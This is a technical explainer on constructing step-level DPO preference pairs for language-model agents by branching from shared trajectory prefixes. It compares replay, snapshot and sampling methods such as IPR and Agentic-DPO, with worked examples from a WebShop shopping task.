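# Building step-level preference pairs for language-model agents by branching from a shared trajectory prefix

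## Agents, trajectories and preference pairs

A language-model agent is a language model connected to an environment it can act on, such as a website, a database or a text game. The model writes an action, the environment carries it out and returns an observation, and the model reads the observation before writing its next action. Developers usually begin with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which raises the probability of the steps in recordings of successful attempts. Step-level preference training normally comes afterwards. The developer returns to a situation the agent has already reached, obtains two different next actions, determines which is better, and trains the model to prefer it.

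Take a small shopping task. Yao, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *WebShop*, built a simulated online store and collected written shopping requests for it. One request is for black-and-blue sneakers that suit rainy weather, have puffy soles and cost less than 90 dollars. Suppose the store stocks a suitable pair at 75 dollars, in black-and-blue and in plain black. A successful attempt could then run as follows:

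1. search for "waterproof sneakers soft sole"
2. open the page of the 75-dollar pair
3. click the colour option "black and blue"
4. click "Buy"

Each line is a *step*, which is one turn of the agent and consists of the action and any reasoning the model writes before it. After each of the first three steps, the store returns an observation, here the text of the next page. The *trajectory* is the full record of the instruction, actions and observations, in order. The *prefix* of a step is everything in the trajectory before it, so the prefix of step 3 runs from the shopper's request to the product page. The *state* is the condition of the environment just before a step. At step 3, the product page is open and no colour is selected. If two attempts diverge there, that state is their *branch point*, and the rest of each attempt is a *continuation*.

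The store computes a *final reward* between 0 and 1 only after the purchase. It counts how many of the requested attributes and options the product matches, adds one if the price is low enough, and divides by the number of requirements it checked. A further factor lowers the score for the wrong kind of product. The sneaker request contains two attributes ("waterproof" and "soft sole"), one option (the colour) and a price limit. The attempt above scores 4/4. An attempt that clicks "black" at step 3 and then buys scores 3/4, but this score does not identify which step was wrong.

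Four environments recur in this research. In WebShop, an agent must find, configure and buy a product that fits a written request, in a store of 1.18 million products. In ALFWorld (Shridhar, Yuan et al., 2020), it must do household chores through text commands, such as putting a washed apple in the fridge. In InterCodeSQL, from *InterCode* (Yang, Prabhakar et al., 2023), it must answer a question by writing database queries and reading the results. In τ-bench (Yao, Shinn et al., 2024), it must serve a simulated customer of a shop or an airline, using conversation and database tools, while following a written company policy. WebShop and InterCodeSQL give partial credit, while ALFWorld and τ-bench reward only full success.

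### The DPO loss

Most of the methods train with direct preference optimisation (DPO), the work of Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*. A preference pair consists of a prompt $x$, a chosen response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$ (for "win" and "lose"). The loss on one pair is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\rho(y_w) - \rho(y_l)]\big), \qquad \rho(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x),$$

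and training minimises the average of $\mathcal{L}$ over all pairs. Here $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model in training, with parameters $\theta$, writes $y$ after $x$. The reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the model, normally from the end of SFT. The log ratio $\rho(y)$, the logarithm of the first probability divided by the second, therefore measures how far training has raised or lowered a response since then. The logistic function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns the difference into a number between 0 and 1. The constant $\beta$ comes from the objective behind the loss, where it sets the price of drifting away from the reference policy.

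For a step-level pair, $x$ is the prefix and the two responses are alternative next steps. Let $x$ be everything up to the product page, and give the two colour clicks these invented probabilities:

| Step | Reference policy | Model in training | Log ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| "black and blue" (chosen) | 0.30 | 0.45 | ln 1.5 = 0.405 |
| "black" (rejected) | 0.50 | 0.30 | ln 0.6 = −0.511 |

The log ratios differ by 0.916. With $\beta = 0.1$, the value inside $\sigma$, called the margin, is 0.092, and the loss is $-\log \sigma(0.092) = 0.648$. Before training, the two models were identical, so both log ratios were zero and the loss was $\log 2 = 0.693$. A fairly large change in behaviour has therefore reduced the loss only slightly, and the gradient is still substantial. With $\beta = 0.5$, the same probabilities give a loss of 0.490.

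DPO needs no separate reward model because the reward can be written in terms of the policy. For any reward $r$, Rafailov and colleagues take the policy $\pi$ that best trades reward against drift from the reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and write the reward as $r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$. $Z(x)$ is a sum over too many possible responses to compute, but it depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when one subtracts the rewards of two responses to the same prompt.

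Shi, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Multi-Turn Preference Optimization for Language Agents*, object that this fails over many turns, because two trajectories pass through different states, each state has its own $Z$, and these do not cancel. The objection is weaker when the environment is deterministic, as WebShop is. The model's own text then determines everything that follows, so with a single final reward one can treat the whole attempt as one long response to the instruction. The objection applies when the environment is random, as with τ-bench's simulated customer. A pair of single steps from one prefix avoids the problem in both cases, because both steps follow the same text and share one $Z$.

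### Comparing whole trajectories

The most direct way to apply DPO to agents is to treat the entire attempt as the response. Song, Yin and colleagues (2024) did this in *Trial and Error* with a method called exploration-based trajectory optimisation (ETO). They first fine-tuned a model on expert trajectories, then had it try each training task once. Wherever its final reward differed from the expert's, they paired the two trajectories, with the higher-scoring one as chosen and the other as rejected. They trained the agent on these pairs with DPO, and the new agent could retry the same tasks to collect new failures.

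The log-probability of a trajectory $e$ given the instruction $u$ is a sum over its steps,

$$\log \pi_\theta(e \mid u) = \sum_{t=1}^{n} \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid e_{t-1}),$$

where $a_t$ is step $t$ and $e_{t-1}$ is its prefix. Observations stay out of the sum, since the environment wrote them.

Suppose the student, the model in training, words its search differently from the expert and types "rain shoes puffy sole". The search works, and the student opens the right product, clicks "black", which is the wrong colour, and buys. Its reward is 0.75 and the expert's is 1, so the student's trajectory becomes the rejected one. All four of its steps enter the loss with the same coefficient; *Masking Frequent Tokens Sharpens Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) makes the same point about individual tokens. Training on this pair therefore pushes down the probability of the good search and the good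 product choice with the same weight as that of the wrong colour.

With enough data, some of this should average out because good searches also occur in successful attempts, but it averages out poorly in ETO, where the chosen trajectory is usually the expert's and seldom contains the student's own sound phrasing. Longer trajectories make the problem worse, since one mistake in fourteen steps leaves thirteen sound steps on the rejected side. The expert trajectories that Song and colleagues used averaged 4.9 turns on WebShop and 14.4 in ScienceWorld, a simulated science laboratory. They acknowledge the limitation that ETO in effect assumes the agent went wrong from its first step.

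### What a shared prefix does

Suppose instead that the student starts from the expert's product page, so that the two trajectories share their first two steps word for word, observations included. Let $k$ be the number of shared steps, and write $\delta_t = \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid e_{t-1}) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t \mid e_{t-1})$ for the log ratio of step $t$. If the chosen trajectory has $n$ steps and the rejected one $m$, the margin of trajectory DPO is

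$$\beta\left[\left(\sum_{t=1}^{k}\delta_t + \sum_{t=k+1}^{n}\delta_t^{w}\right) - \left(\sum_{t=1}^{k}\delta_t + \sum_{t=k+1}^{m}\delta_t^{l}\right)\right] = \beta\left[\sum_{t=k+1}^{n}\delta_t^{w} - \sum_{t=k+1}^{m}\delta_t^{l}\right].$$

The two sums up to $k$ cancel because they cover the same tokens in the same contexts. The remaining terms equal the DPO margin for a pair whose prompt is the shared prefix and whose responses are the two continuations.

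In the shopping task, suppose training has raised the probability of the search from 0.02 to 0.03 and that of opening the product from 0.40 to 0.50. This adds 0.405 + 0.223 = 0.628 to both sides, which cancels in the subtraction. If the probability of "Buy" has not changed on either side, the loss is still 0.648, as it was for the two colour clicks alone.

Branching therefore changes the data but need not change the loss. In *Full-Step-DPO*, Xu, Mao and colleagues (2025) criticize an earlier step-level method for keeping the ordinary loss, saying that it "resembles more of a data construction method". The description is accurate, but it is hard to see why this is a weakness.

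With the standard loss, the shared tokens cancel out of both the loss and its gradient, so masking them changes nothing beyond numerical noise. Some training code masks them anyway, and *Marco-o1 v2* (2025) presents such a mask as a way to make the model focus on the part where two answers differ.

*TAB-PO* (2026) points out that when the model is unsure of the shared tokens, DPO gives it no signal to become more confident in them. A pair that branches at the product page therefore teaches nothing about how to find the product. The model has to learn that from SFT or from pairs that branch earlier.

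The cancellation also stops at the first difference. Both attempts end with "Buy", but one "Buy" follows a click on "black and blue" and the other a click on "black", so they have different conditional probabilities, and the loss raises the first and lowers the second. That helps here, but in general everything after the branch point enters the comparison, good or bad, unless the developer cuts the continuations short.

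The result also does not hold for every variant of DPO. Shi and colleagues' DMPO loss multiplies the log ratio of step $t$ (counting from zero) by $\gamma^t(1-\gamma^{T-t})/(1-\gamma^T)$, where $T$ is the length of the trajectory and $\gamma$ is a discount factor below 1. The weight therefore depends on $T$. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the second step gets a weight of 0.71 in a four-step trajectory and 0.82 in an eight-step one. If the shorter attempt is the chosen one, a second step that both attempts share has a net weight of −0.12, so training pushes its probability down. This does not happen when the two trajectories have equal length.

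### From mathematics to agents

Step-level pairs spread first in mathematical reasoning, after researchers had found that DPO on whole solutions helped little there. *Monte Carlo Tree Search Boosts Reasoning via Iterative Preference Learning* (Xie, Goyal and colleagues, May 2024) grew a tree of partial solutions and, at each depth, paired the candidate steps with the highest and lowest estimated values. *Step-DPO* (Lai, Tian and colleagues, June 2024) applied preferences to single reasoning steps, pairing the first wrong step in a solution with a correct step from the same prefix. *Step-Controlled DPO* (Lu, Zhou and colleagues, July 2024) started with a correct solution, restarted the model partway through it, sampling more randomly until the model reached a wrong answer, and applied the loss only to what followed the restart.

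Step-level preference pairs were soon applied to agents, and one attempt predates all three of these papers. In March 2024 Song and colleagues tried a step-wise version of ETO, in which the agent replayed the expert's first steps and then chose the next one itself, but training was less stable than with whole trajectories. In June, Xiong, Song and colleagues returned to the idea in *Watch Every Step! LLM Agent Learning via Iterative Step-Level Process Refinement* (2024). Their method, IPR, scores each step by continuing the task from it several times. In August, Agent Q, a web-navigation system, used pairs from a search tree. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey from late 2025, treats step-level data for long agent tasks as an extension of the work in mathematics. One of its examples is CausalFlow, which intervenes on a failed run to find the step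 that caused the failure and pairs that step with a corrected one.

In a written mathematical solution, the text is the whole state. Xie and colleagues define the state as the prefix of the reasoning chain, so copying the prefix restores the state completely. An agent's environment has its own state, and the text reveals only part of it, so copying the text is not enough to restore that state. WebShop does not show the agent the attributes it scores. In τ-bench neither the agent nor the customer can look into the database directly, and in ALFWorld a mug may be in a drawer that the agent has not opened. Papers also use the word "state" differently. Shi and colleagues use it for the accumulated text, whereas Xiong and colleagues write $e_{t-1}$ for the text and $s_t$ for the condition of the environment.

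The difference affects both how a pair is labelled and how it is made. The model can condition only on the text, but the final reward depends on the true state. Suppose two alternative steps open drawer 1 and drawer 2, and the mug happens to be in drawer 1. The reward will favour drawer 1 even though nothing in the prefix indicated that the mug was there, so a model trained on that pair learns to prefer a lucky guess. Making the pair is the more practical difficulty, because pasting the prefix back into the context restores the model's input but leaves the database, the open web page and the drawers as they were after the last attempt.

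## Choosing a branch point and returning to it

The most direct way to restore the environment is to reset it and repeat the prefix's actions. In the shopping task, a program would reload the store, enter the recorded search and open the recorded product page. The agent then has the same text in its context and the same page open, and can try a different colour. *Rollout Pass-Rate Control* (2026) does this without special restoration code. Its training system passes the saved model responses through the parser and executor that normally handle new ones, so the environment executes the prefix's actions as usual but the model generates nothing during the prefix.

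### Replaying the prefix

That work adds up. *RegHarness* (2026), on agents that control a robot by writing code, gives a formula for it. Testing an alternative at step $k$ takes $k$ executed steps, of which $k-1$ are repeats. $N$ tests at steps $k_1, \dots, k_N$ therefore take

$$B = \sum_{t=1}^{N} k_t$$

executed steps, and the repeated share is $(B-N)/B$. Trying one alternative at each step of a 14-step trajectory takes 1 + 2 + … + 14 = 105 executed steps, and 91 of them (87%) are repeats. If the agent then plays every alternative to the end, and attempts keep their length, each branch costs 14 executed steps. That is as much environment time as a fresh attempt, so replay saves only the model's writing.

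Replay also requires the same actions to lead to the same state, and this can fail even in a simulator. In two of the robot tasks in *RegHarness*, a cabinet settles differently after each reset. *Lost in Recovery* (2026) replays recorded actions for agents that operate a computer through its graphical interface, where a window that opens a moment late can disrupt the rest of the sequence. It retries a failed replay up to three times and then drops the case. This is sensible, but it makes states behind slow or unstable interfaces less likely to appear in the data.

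A developer has to detect failed replays before dropping them. *SERO* (2026) compares the restored prompt and the list of permitted actions with the original record, and discards the branch if either differs. This check covers only what the agent can see, so it would miss a mug in the wrong closed drawer. *Occamy-1.0* (2026), the technical report of a model for office work, describes a stricter check on the environment itself, which compares fingerprints of its state and the conditions the grader relies on.

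### Restoring a snapshot

The alternative is to save the environment at the branch point and load the saved copy for each new attempt. The work needed to return there then no longer depends on how many steps came before.

In *DeltaBox*, Dong, Du and colleagues (2026) compared ways of restoring an agent's earlier state on software-repair tasks. Copying the files back and replaying the actions took 14.2 seconds per restore. About half of that time was spent re-executing actions, and most of the rest restarting the agent. Two existing systems that snapshot a whole virtual machine restored it in 0.4 and 0.6 seconds, but took about a second for each save. DeltaBox stores only what changed since the previous snapshot and restores in 1.86 milliseconds on average. Its saves run while the agent waits for the language model. In tree search, which constantly returns to earlier states, this cut the share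 of time spent saving and restoring from 39–51% to 1–2%.

A snapshot needs to cover running programs as well as files. If only the files are restored, a program left running still has old file contents in memory that no longer match the disk, so Dong and colleagues save files and process memory together. *Learning Which Evidence-Seeking Decisions Matter* (2026) also includes the state of the tools, counters and random-number generators. Restoring the generators starts two branches from the same random state, which makes comparing them fairer. A developer who wants several independent rollouts from one state has to reseed the generators.

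Snapshots also cannot restore state outside the machine. *Planarian* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that corrects records in a remote database and writes a local report of its changes. A rollback removes the report but leaves the corrections in the database. Their system therefore records a compensating action for each supported remote change, for instance keeping a database row's old values so it can write them back. This works only where the service offers a way to undo the change. *AgentRewind* (2026) lists network requests and calls to external services among the effects that its rewinds do not undo.

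### Live websites, random replies and payments

On a live website, neither method restores the state. In *Agent Q*, Putta, Mills and colleagues (2024) trained an agent to book tables on OpenTable, a restaurant reservation site where the available times can change between attempts. If the 7 p.m. table disappears between two branches, the step tried second looks worse for a reason unrelated to the agent. They acknowledge that their search needs to roll actions back, which is not always possible in realistic online settings.

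Randomness is less of a problem when the developer controls its source. In τ-bench, a language model plays the customer. If it answers a replayed question differently, the rest of the recorded prefix no longer fits the conversation. The developer can prevent this by copying the recorded conversation into the customer model's context and re-executing only the database calls. After the branch point, the customer model generates new replies, and the two continuations may differ for that reason alone.

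Payments are worse, because if the prefix contains one, every replay makes it again. Restoring from a snapshot taken after the payment avoids this, but any payment after the branch point still happens once per branch. Recovery can also duplicate a payment by accident. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) explains that an agent tends to word its request slightly differently after a restore, so the outside service treats it as new. In the manual *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training: What Broke & Why*, Verma (2026) therefore allows no irreversible actions in training. Only the finished product may take them, with human confirmation for the risky ones.

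### Sampling a step without executing it

A developer can sample a different next step without restoring the environment by pasting the prefix into the model's context and not executing the step it generates. *Agentic-DPO* (Chen and Yuille, 2026) does this along expert trajectories. The method needs only a few short generations per state, and it works on recordings of websites that no longer exist.

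However, the sampled step is never executed, so it produces no new page or final reward. The label must instead come from another source, usually the expert's own choice or a judge. If the student clicks a different link that would have worked equally well and the step is labeled incorrect, the environment provides no feedback to correct that label.

### Matching states across attempts

Separate attempts at the same task sometimes reach the same page and then diverge. Pairing their next steps requires no replay or new samples. Verma does this for a web agent, using logs of Claude, a stronger model, performing the tasks. A checking program has marked each logged step as a pass or fail. In the manual's example, the task requires high priority, and the step fails because it sets the priority field to "Low".

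The code groups the steps by the page's address, a hash of its structure (a short code that changes when the structure does) and the goal. Within each group, it pairs every passing step with every failing one, so a page with 20 passes and 20 failures contributes 400 pairs, while a page with one of each contributes one. Pages where every step passed, or every step failed, contribute none. Common pages with mixed results can dominate the training data unless the developer limits how many pairs each page contributes.

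The three-part key also leaves out what the agent did before it reached the page. Verma describes the shared prompt as the screenshot, the page structure and the goal, and for an agent that sees nothing else, the match is exact. Many agents see more. Agent Q's input, for example, consists of all the agent's earlier actions plus the current page, so the right next step on the same page can depend on those actions.

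Suppose the shopper wants the *cheapest* suitable sneakers, and two attempts reach the page of the 75-dollar pair:

| Attempt | What it did earlier | Step on this page | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Opened this pair first | "Description" | pass |
| B | Looked at every other pair and returned to this one as the cheapest | "Back to search" | fail |

Both verdicts are reasonable, because attempt A is checking whether the shoes are waterproof and attempt B is repeating a finished search. The address, page and goal are identical, so the code pairs the two steps. It uses the history from A, the passing attempt, as the prompt, with "Description" as chosen and "Back to search" as rejected. But A has not compared any prices yet, so going back to the search would have been a sound step. Training on this pair discourages the agent from comparing prices when it still needs to.

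Adding the earlier actions and observations to the key would fix this but would eliminate most of the matches. If two attempts have a one-in-two chance of choosing the same step at each turn, they share their first three steps in one case out of eight and their first ten in one out of 1,024. Matching therefore suits short tasks, large collections of logs, and agents whose only input is the current page. It also cannot supply an alternative that is missing from the logs.

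### Where to branch

Any step of a trajectory can be a branch point, but many steps yield no preference pair. *PivotRL* (2026), from NVIDIA, measured how many states are uninformative in a closely related setting, reinforcement learning without DPO pairs. It samples several next actions at a state on an expert's trajectory and scores each as acceptable or not. An action's weight in the update is its score minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation, so every weight is zero if all the actions succeed or all fail. This happened at 71% of randomly chosen turns on SWE-Bench, a software-repair benchmark, and τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench.

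*PivotRL* therefore tests every turn in advance with a frozen copy of the model. It keeps turns whose scores vary and have an average below a threshold, so the remaining states are fairly difficult and have mixed outcomes. On τ²-bench, training on the filtered turns reached 63.8%, compared with 59.7% for random turns and 58.4% for SFT on the same data. These are the best scores from each training run, so all three are somewhat inflated. The filter also depends on the scorer. For SWE-Bench, the scorer checks only whether the sampled action calls the same tool as the expert, so two edits to different files count as equally good. On that benchmark, the method reached 32.7%, below the 37.4% for SFT.

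The same logic applies to preference pairs, with one important difference. When the chosen step comes from the expert, the student only has to supply a wrong one. When both steps come from the student, its samples must disagree. Suppose the student samples four steps independently and the expert is always right. The chance of obtaining a pair is $1-p^4$ with the expert's step and $1-p^4-(1-p)^4$ without it, where $p$ is the chance that one sampled step is right:

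| Chance that a sampled step is right | Pair with the expert's step | Pair from the student's samples alone |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 0% |
| 5% | over 99.9% | 19% |
| 50% | 94% | 88% |
| 95% | 19% | 19% |
| 100% | 0% | 0% |

Branching at every expert step concentrates the data on states where the student is usually wrong. If the developer instead branches where the samples disagree, most of the data comes from states the student already solves some of the time, and a state it never solves gives no signal, however often the developer returns to it.

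Sampling several steps at every point takes a lot of compute, so a less demanding rule is to branch only where the student is uncertain. The usual measure is the entropy of its next-token probabilities, $H = -\sum_v p(v)\log p(v)$, which the developer can record while the agent runs. If the student gives "black and blue" and "black" a probability of 0.5 each, the entropy is 0.69. If it gives one of them 0.99, the entropy is 0.06, whether or not that one is correct. The rule therefore misses steps where the student clicks the wrong colour with high confidence. It can also waste samples on differences in wording, since a student that splits its probability between "rain shoes" and "waterproof sneakers" has high entropy although both searches may work.

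### Forcing a fork at a named decision

Sometimes the developer knows which decision needs attention. *Skill or Skip?* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that can call skills, which are stored procedures such as "heat object". Calling one is often a mistake. In one ALFWorld task, the agent only had to put a tomato on the microwave. It called the heating skill, put the tomato down elsewhere, called the skill twice more without success, and took 18 steps to finish a task that needs about six. The agent still completed the task, so the final reward did not reveal the problem.

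Their method, SelSkill, finds candidate states by entropy. From each recorded attempt it takes the three most uncertain positions after skill calls and the three most uncertain positions elsewhere. At each one, a temporary instruction makes the agent call the skill in one branch and skip it in the other. The agent then continues normally to the end of the task, and the developers order the two outcomes as follows:

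- If only one branch succeeds, it is the chosen one.
- If both succeed, the one with fewer steps after the fork is chosen.
- If both fail, they discard the pair.

Before training, they restore the original prompt so that both branches follow the same prefix. A mask limits the loss to the first three turns after the fork. Forcing guarantees that both options appear, even where the student would almost always pick the same one, but the forced step may be one the student would seldom write without the instruction.

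Chen and colleagues also compared three ways of choosing where to fork, using equal amounts of training data:

| Where to fork | Pairs per game | Pairs that favour the skill | ALFWorld success after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every skill call | 0.18 | 31% | 82.8% |
| Random positions | 0.68 | 16% | 80.5% |
| Uncertain positions | 0.57 | 24% | 82.8% |

Forking at every skill call took about three times as much sampling as forking at uncertain positions and gave the same success rate. The 2.3-point advantage over random positions is weak evidence for choosing positions by entropy, because the percentages are consistent with a test set of 128 games, where 2.3 points is three games. The choice of positions had a clearer effect on how often the pairs favoured calling a skill. Most pairs favoured skipping under all three rules, and the trained agent did call fewer skills. In the full method,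 which also used pairs of whole trajectories, calls fell from 2.55 to 0.44 per game over three rounds of training, while success rose from 75.8% to 86.7%.

Chen and colleagues collected new pairs with the latest model in each round, but found fewer as the agent improved. By the third round, few forks still gave a usable comparison. A fourth round lowered success to 85.2%, which they attributed to overfitting on the few remaining pairs. The games that the agent still lost added few pairs, because a fork where both branches fail produces none.

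## Sampling alternatives along an expert's path

A recorded expert trajectory contains a good next step for every state in it, so the simplest way to build pairs is to follow it. Before each expert step, the program gives the student the expert's prefix and has it propose the next step. If the student's step is worse, it becomes the rejected step and the expert's becomes the chosen one. The four-step shopping trajectory has four such branch points. Xiong and colleagues explore this way because a correct step is available whenever the student errs and because the student cannot stray far from the task.

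The methods differ in how they determine that the student's step is worse. IPR finishes the task from both steps and compares the results. Agentic-DPO treats any step that differs from the expert's as worse.

### IPR: finishing the task from both steps

The expert trajectories in IPR came from people and GPT-4. For WebShop, Xiong and colleagues combined human recordings with GPT-4 attempts and kept trajectories with a final reward above 0.7. For InterCodeSQL, they kept only GPT-4 attempts with full reward. The human demonstrations for ALFWorld contained actions but no reasoning, so GPT-4 added it afterwards.

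They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B, a small open model, on these trajectories. The result served as the first student, and a frozen copy of it served as the *scorer*, which estimates how good a step is. At each step of an expert trajectory, the procedure runs as follows:

1. The student reads the expert's prefix and writes its own next step at temperature 0, which means that it always takes the most probable token. It then carries on to the end of the task and receives a final reward.
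2. The scorer finishes the task five times after the expert's step and five times after the student's step. It samples at temperature 1, so these rollouts differ. The average final reward of each five is a Monte Carlo estimate of the step value, the reward the scorer can expect after taking that step. A step that ends the task needs no rollouts, because its value is the reward itself.
3. The pair has to pass two tests. In the step-value test, the expert's step must beat the student's by more than a threshold. In the final-reward test, the student's attempt from item 1 must have earned less than the expert's trajectory.
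4. If it passes both, the expert's continuation becomes the chosen response and the student's continuation the rejected one, with the shared prefix as the prompt.

The student then trains on these pairs and on pairs of whole trajectories, with an SFT term added to the loss. The updated student samples alternatives along the same expert paths, and the process repeats. Xiong and colleagues capped it at four rounds.

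The threshold differs by benchmark, and so does its strictness:

| Benchmark | Threshold | Smallest lead over five rollouts that passes |
|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 0.5 | three more successes |
| InterCodeSQL | 0.1 | a total of just over 0.5 reward points |
| WebShop | 0.01 | a total of just over 0.05 reward points |

This threshold is very easy to pass on WebShop. Each requirement in the sneaker task is worth 0.25, so a single rollout that misses one requirement is enough to pass it.

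Each state can require eleven continuations, one from the student and ten from the scorer. On WebShop, three rounds of IPR took 5.3 hours on eight GPUs, compared with 2.5 hours for ETO and one hour for SFT.

Gao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Solving the Granularity Mismatch*, reuse the IPR construction and add a coarser version. They divide the expert's trajectory into groups of consecutive steps, for instance by asking GPT-4o to mark sub-tasks such as finding an object. For each group, the student starts from the prefix that precedes it and writes a group of the same length. They argue that a few rollouts per step give noisy estimates, and that grouping steps spreads the same rollouts over fewer decisions. Groups also suit sub-tasks like fetching an apple from the fridge, where walking there, opening the door and taking the apple have little value separately.

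### Agentic-DPO: taking the expert's step as better

Rollouts are slow because the agent has to wait for the environment at every turn. Deng, Dou and colleagues (2024) left them out for this reason in *From Novice to Expert*. In the DPO version of their method, StepAgent, the student writes one step after each expert prefix. Training uses the expert's step as the preferred one and the student's as the rejected one, without running the student's step. They want the student's actions to follow the same distribution as the expert's, so they treat every difference from the expert as something to correct and don't need to test the student's step.

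Chen and Yuille keep this assumption in Agentic-DPO but filter the student's steps first:

1. Fine-tune the student on the expert trajectories and freeze a copy as the reference policy.
2. Take a batch of expert steps. For each one, give the current student the expert's prefix and sample four next steps.
3. Discard samples that a parser cannot read as an action.
4. Discard samples that are equivalent to the expert's action, meaning the same tool with the same arguments once formatting and argument order no longer count.
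5. If no sample is left, skip this expert step for the current round. Otherwise, the remaining sample with the highest probability under the student becomes the rejected step.
6. Train on the pairs, then return to item 2 with the updated student. The main experiments used five such rounds.

Training also renders both steps in several formats and keeps an SFT term in the loss. The environment never executes a sampled step. On τ-bench, a training step took 1.6 times as long as an SFT step. GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that runs whole attempts, took 13.6 times as long per step as SFT.

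The parser in item 3 makes the method dependent on the first round of SFT. When Chen and Yuille skipped that stage, the parser discarded all of the student's output and accuracy fell to zero. The parser also prevents badly formatted actions from becoming rejected steps, so the student has to learn the format from the SFT loss.

### How many samples per state

IPR takes a single alternative at temperature 0, which misses errors that the student makes only some of the time. If the student picks the expert's step 70% of the time and something wrong otherwise, sampling at temperature 0 returns the expert's step and yields no preference pair. Four independent samples would include at least one error 76% of the time.

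Sampling more alternatives at each state soon stops helping. Chen and Yuille varied the number of samples on StableToolBench, a tool-calling benchmark, using a model with two billion parameters. Accuracy rose when they increased the number from one to between two and four, then levelled off. They conclude that one plausible mistake per state provides most of the benefit. Deng and colleagues found much the same on WebShop and on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require several searches. Their results improved up to three attempts per state and no further.

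The StepAgent and Agentic-DPO experiments measured different effects of extra sampling. In StepAgent, every extra attempt adds training data, though Deng and colleagues suggest that further attempts by the same student are too similar to add much. In Agentic-DPO, each state contributes at most one preference pair, so extra samples only add candidates for the rejected step. Once the student's most probable mistake is among those candidates, further sampling has no effect.

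Neither result shows how many samples to draw from a much stronger student. A student that is right 95% of the time makes at least one error in 19% of states with four samples and in 56% with sixteen, so a developer might well want more samples to obtain enough pairs.

The samples can also show which of the expert's states are worth training on. *Where to Learn and How Far to Roll Out* (2026), on agents that operate graphical interfaces, selects states where the student's sampled actions differ. The usual filter, as in *PivotRL*, selects states where the actions' scores differ. A state where the student tries several different actions and all are wrong passes the disagreement filter but fails the score filter. In one-step reinforcement learning from expert states, the disagreement filter reached 55.0% on held-out tasks, while the score filter and training on every state both peaked at 50.4%.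 This is encouraging for preference pairs, because when all of the student's samples fail, the expert's step can still supply the chosen side.

### One search in both procedures

Take the first state of the shopping task, where the prefix is just the shopper's request. The expert searched for "waterproof sneakers soft sole" and went on to earn a reward of 1. Suppose that the student's search, if it differs, is also the most probable of its remaining samples:

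| Student's search | How its attempt ends | IPR | Agentic-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| "waterproof sneakers soft sole" | right pair, right colour: 1 | no pair | no pair |
| "black and blue sneakers" | canvas sneakers in the right colour: 0.5 | pair | pair |
| "rain shoes puffy sole" | right pair, right colour: 1 | no pair | pair |
| "rain shoes puffy sole" | right pair, in plain black: 0.75 | depends on the rollouts | pair |

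The search for "black and blue sneakers" is a real mistake because it leaves out the two attributes that matter, and the results do not include the 75-dollar pair. If the scorer averages 0.90 after the expert's search and 0.55 after the student's, the two searches pass both of IPR's tests for a preference pair. Agentic-DPO produces the same chosen and rejected searches without interacting with the store.

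The student's search, "rain shoes puffy sole", finds the right product, so it works as well as the expert's. If the student then finishes correctly, it gets the same reward as the expert, and the final-reward test removes the pair. Agentic-DPO, however, rejects the student's search because its terms differ from the expert's. This does little harm in this task, since training moves the student from one good search to another. But the update only teaches wording, and it makes the student less likely to use words that may be best for another shopper.

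If the student instead clicks "black" two steps after the search, it earns 0.75. The final-reward test no longer helps, because the student did earn less, though not because of its search, so only the rollouts can show that the two searches are equally good. Suppose the scorer picks the right colour half the time after either search. Both searches then have a value of 0.875, but averages of five rollouts vary. The expert's search has the higher average in 38% of cases, always by at least 0.05, which is enough to pass the WebShop threshold. With a threshold of 0.1, it would pass in about 5% of cases. IPR therefore filters out many equally good steps, but far from all of them on WebShop.

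IPR also protects against flawed demonstrations. A demonstration in which the expert buys the plain black pair has a reward of 0.75, which is high enough for it to be included in the WebShop data. If the student clicks "black and blue" on the product page of that trajectory and earns 1, IPR forms no step-level pair. Agentic-DPO would form a pair from the same demonstration, with "black" as the chosen action and "black and blue" as the rejected one. Agentic-DPO therefore needs cleaner demonstrations than IPR does, and developers who use it should probably drop every trajectory without full reward.

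### When a different step is not a mistake

How much this matters depends on how many good steps a typical state allows. A household task may allow only a few, while graphical interfaces usually offer several routes to the same result. *HalluClear* (2026) documents cases in which an automatic comparison with the recorded action flagged an agent's action as an error, but expert annotators confirmed it was correct. In some, the agent used a system command where the recording used an on-screen button, or the reverse. In others, it clicked the icon beside a label instead of the label, or chose a different valid answer to a question that had several.

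Judging whether two actions are the same is even harder in conversation. In their τ-bench data, Chen and Yuille treat a message to the customer as an action called "respond". If actions must have the same tool and the same arguments to count as the same, then, taken literally, two polite requests for an order number would be different decisions whenever their wording differed, and one of them could become the rejected step.

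*PivotRL* offers some evidence, though from reinforcement learning, that treating every departure from the expert's step as an error hurts performance. When only exact copies of that step earned a reward, its score for random τ²-bench turns fell from 59.7%, which was above SFT, to 57.3%, slightly below it. This exact-match check is stricter than Agentic-DPO's, which ignores formatting, and the drop is not large. Still, the result suggests that the equivalence check deserves more care than the choice between two samples and four.

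The check can be improved without involving the environment. For terminal commands, *PivotRL* combines a format check, a text-similarity measure and a language model that judges whether two commands are interchangeable. The same combination could replace item 4 of Agentic-DPO. It would accept "rain shoes" as a sensible search for someone who wants waterproof sneakers, but it could not test whether that search returns the right pair.

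### States the expert never visits

All the prefixes in these methods come from the expert's trajectories. In the shopping task, no prefix contains a click on "black", because the expert never clicked it. The student may well click it in use, and could then fix the mistake by clicking "black and blue" before buying, but none of the pairs teaches it to do so. Chen and Yuille acknowledge that their method cannot discover states that arise only from the student's own behaviour, and that it works best where the expert's trajectories cover the important decisions.

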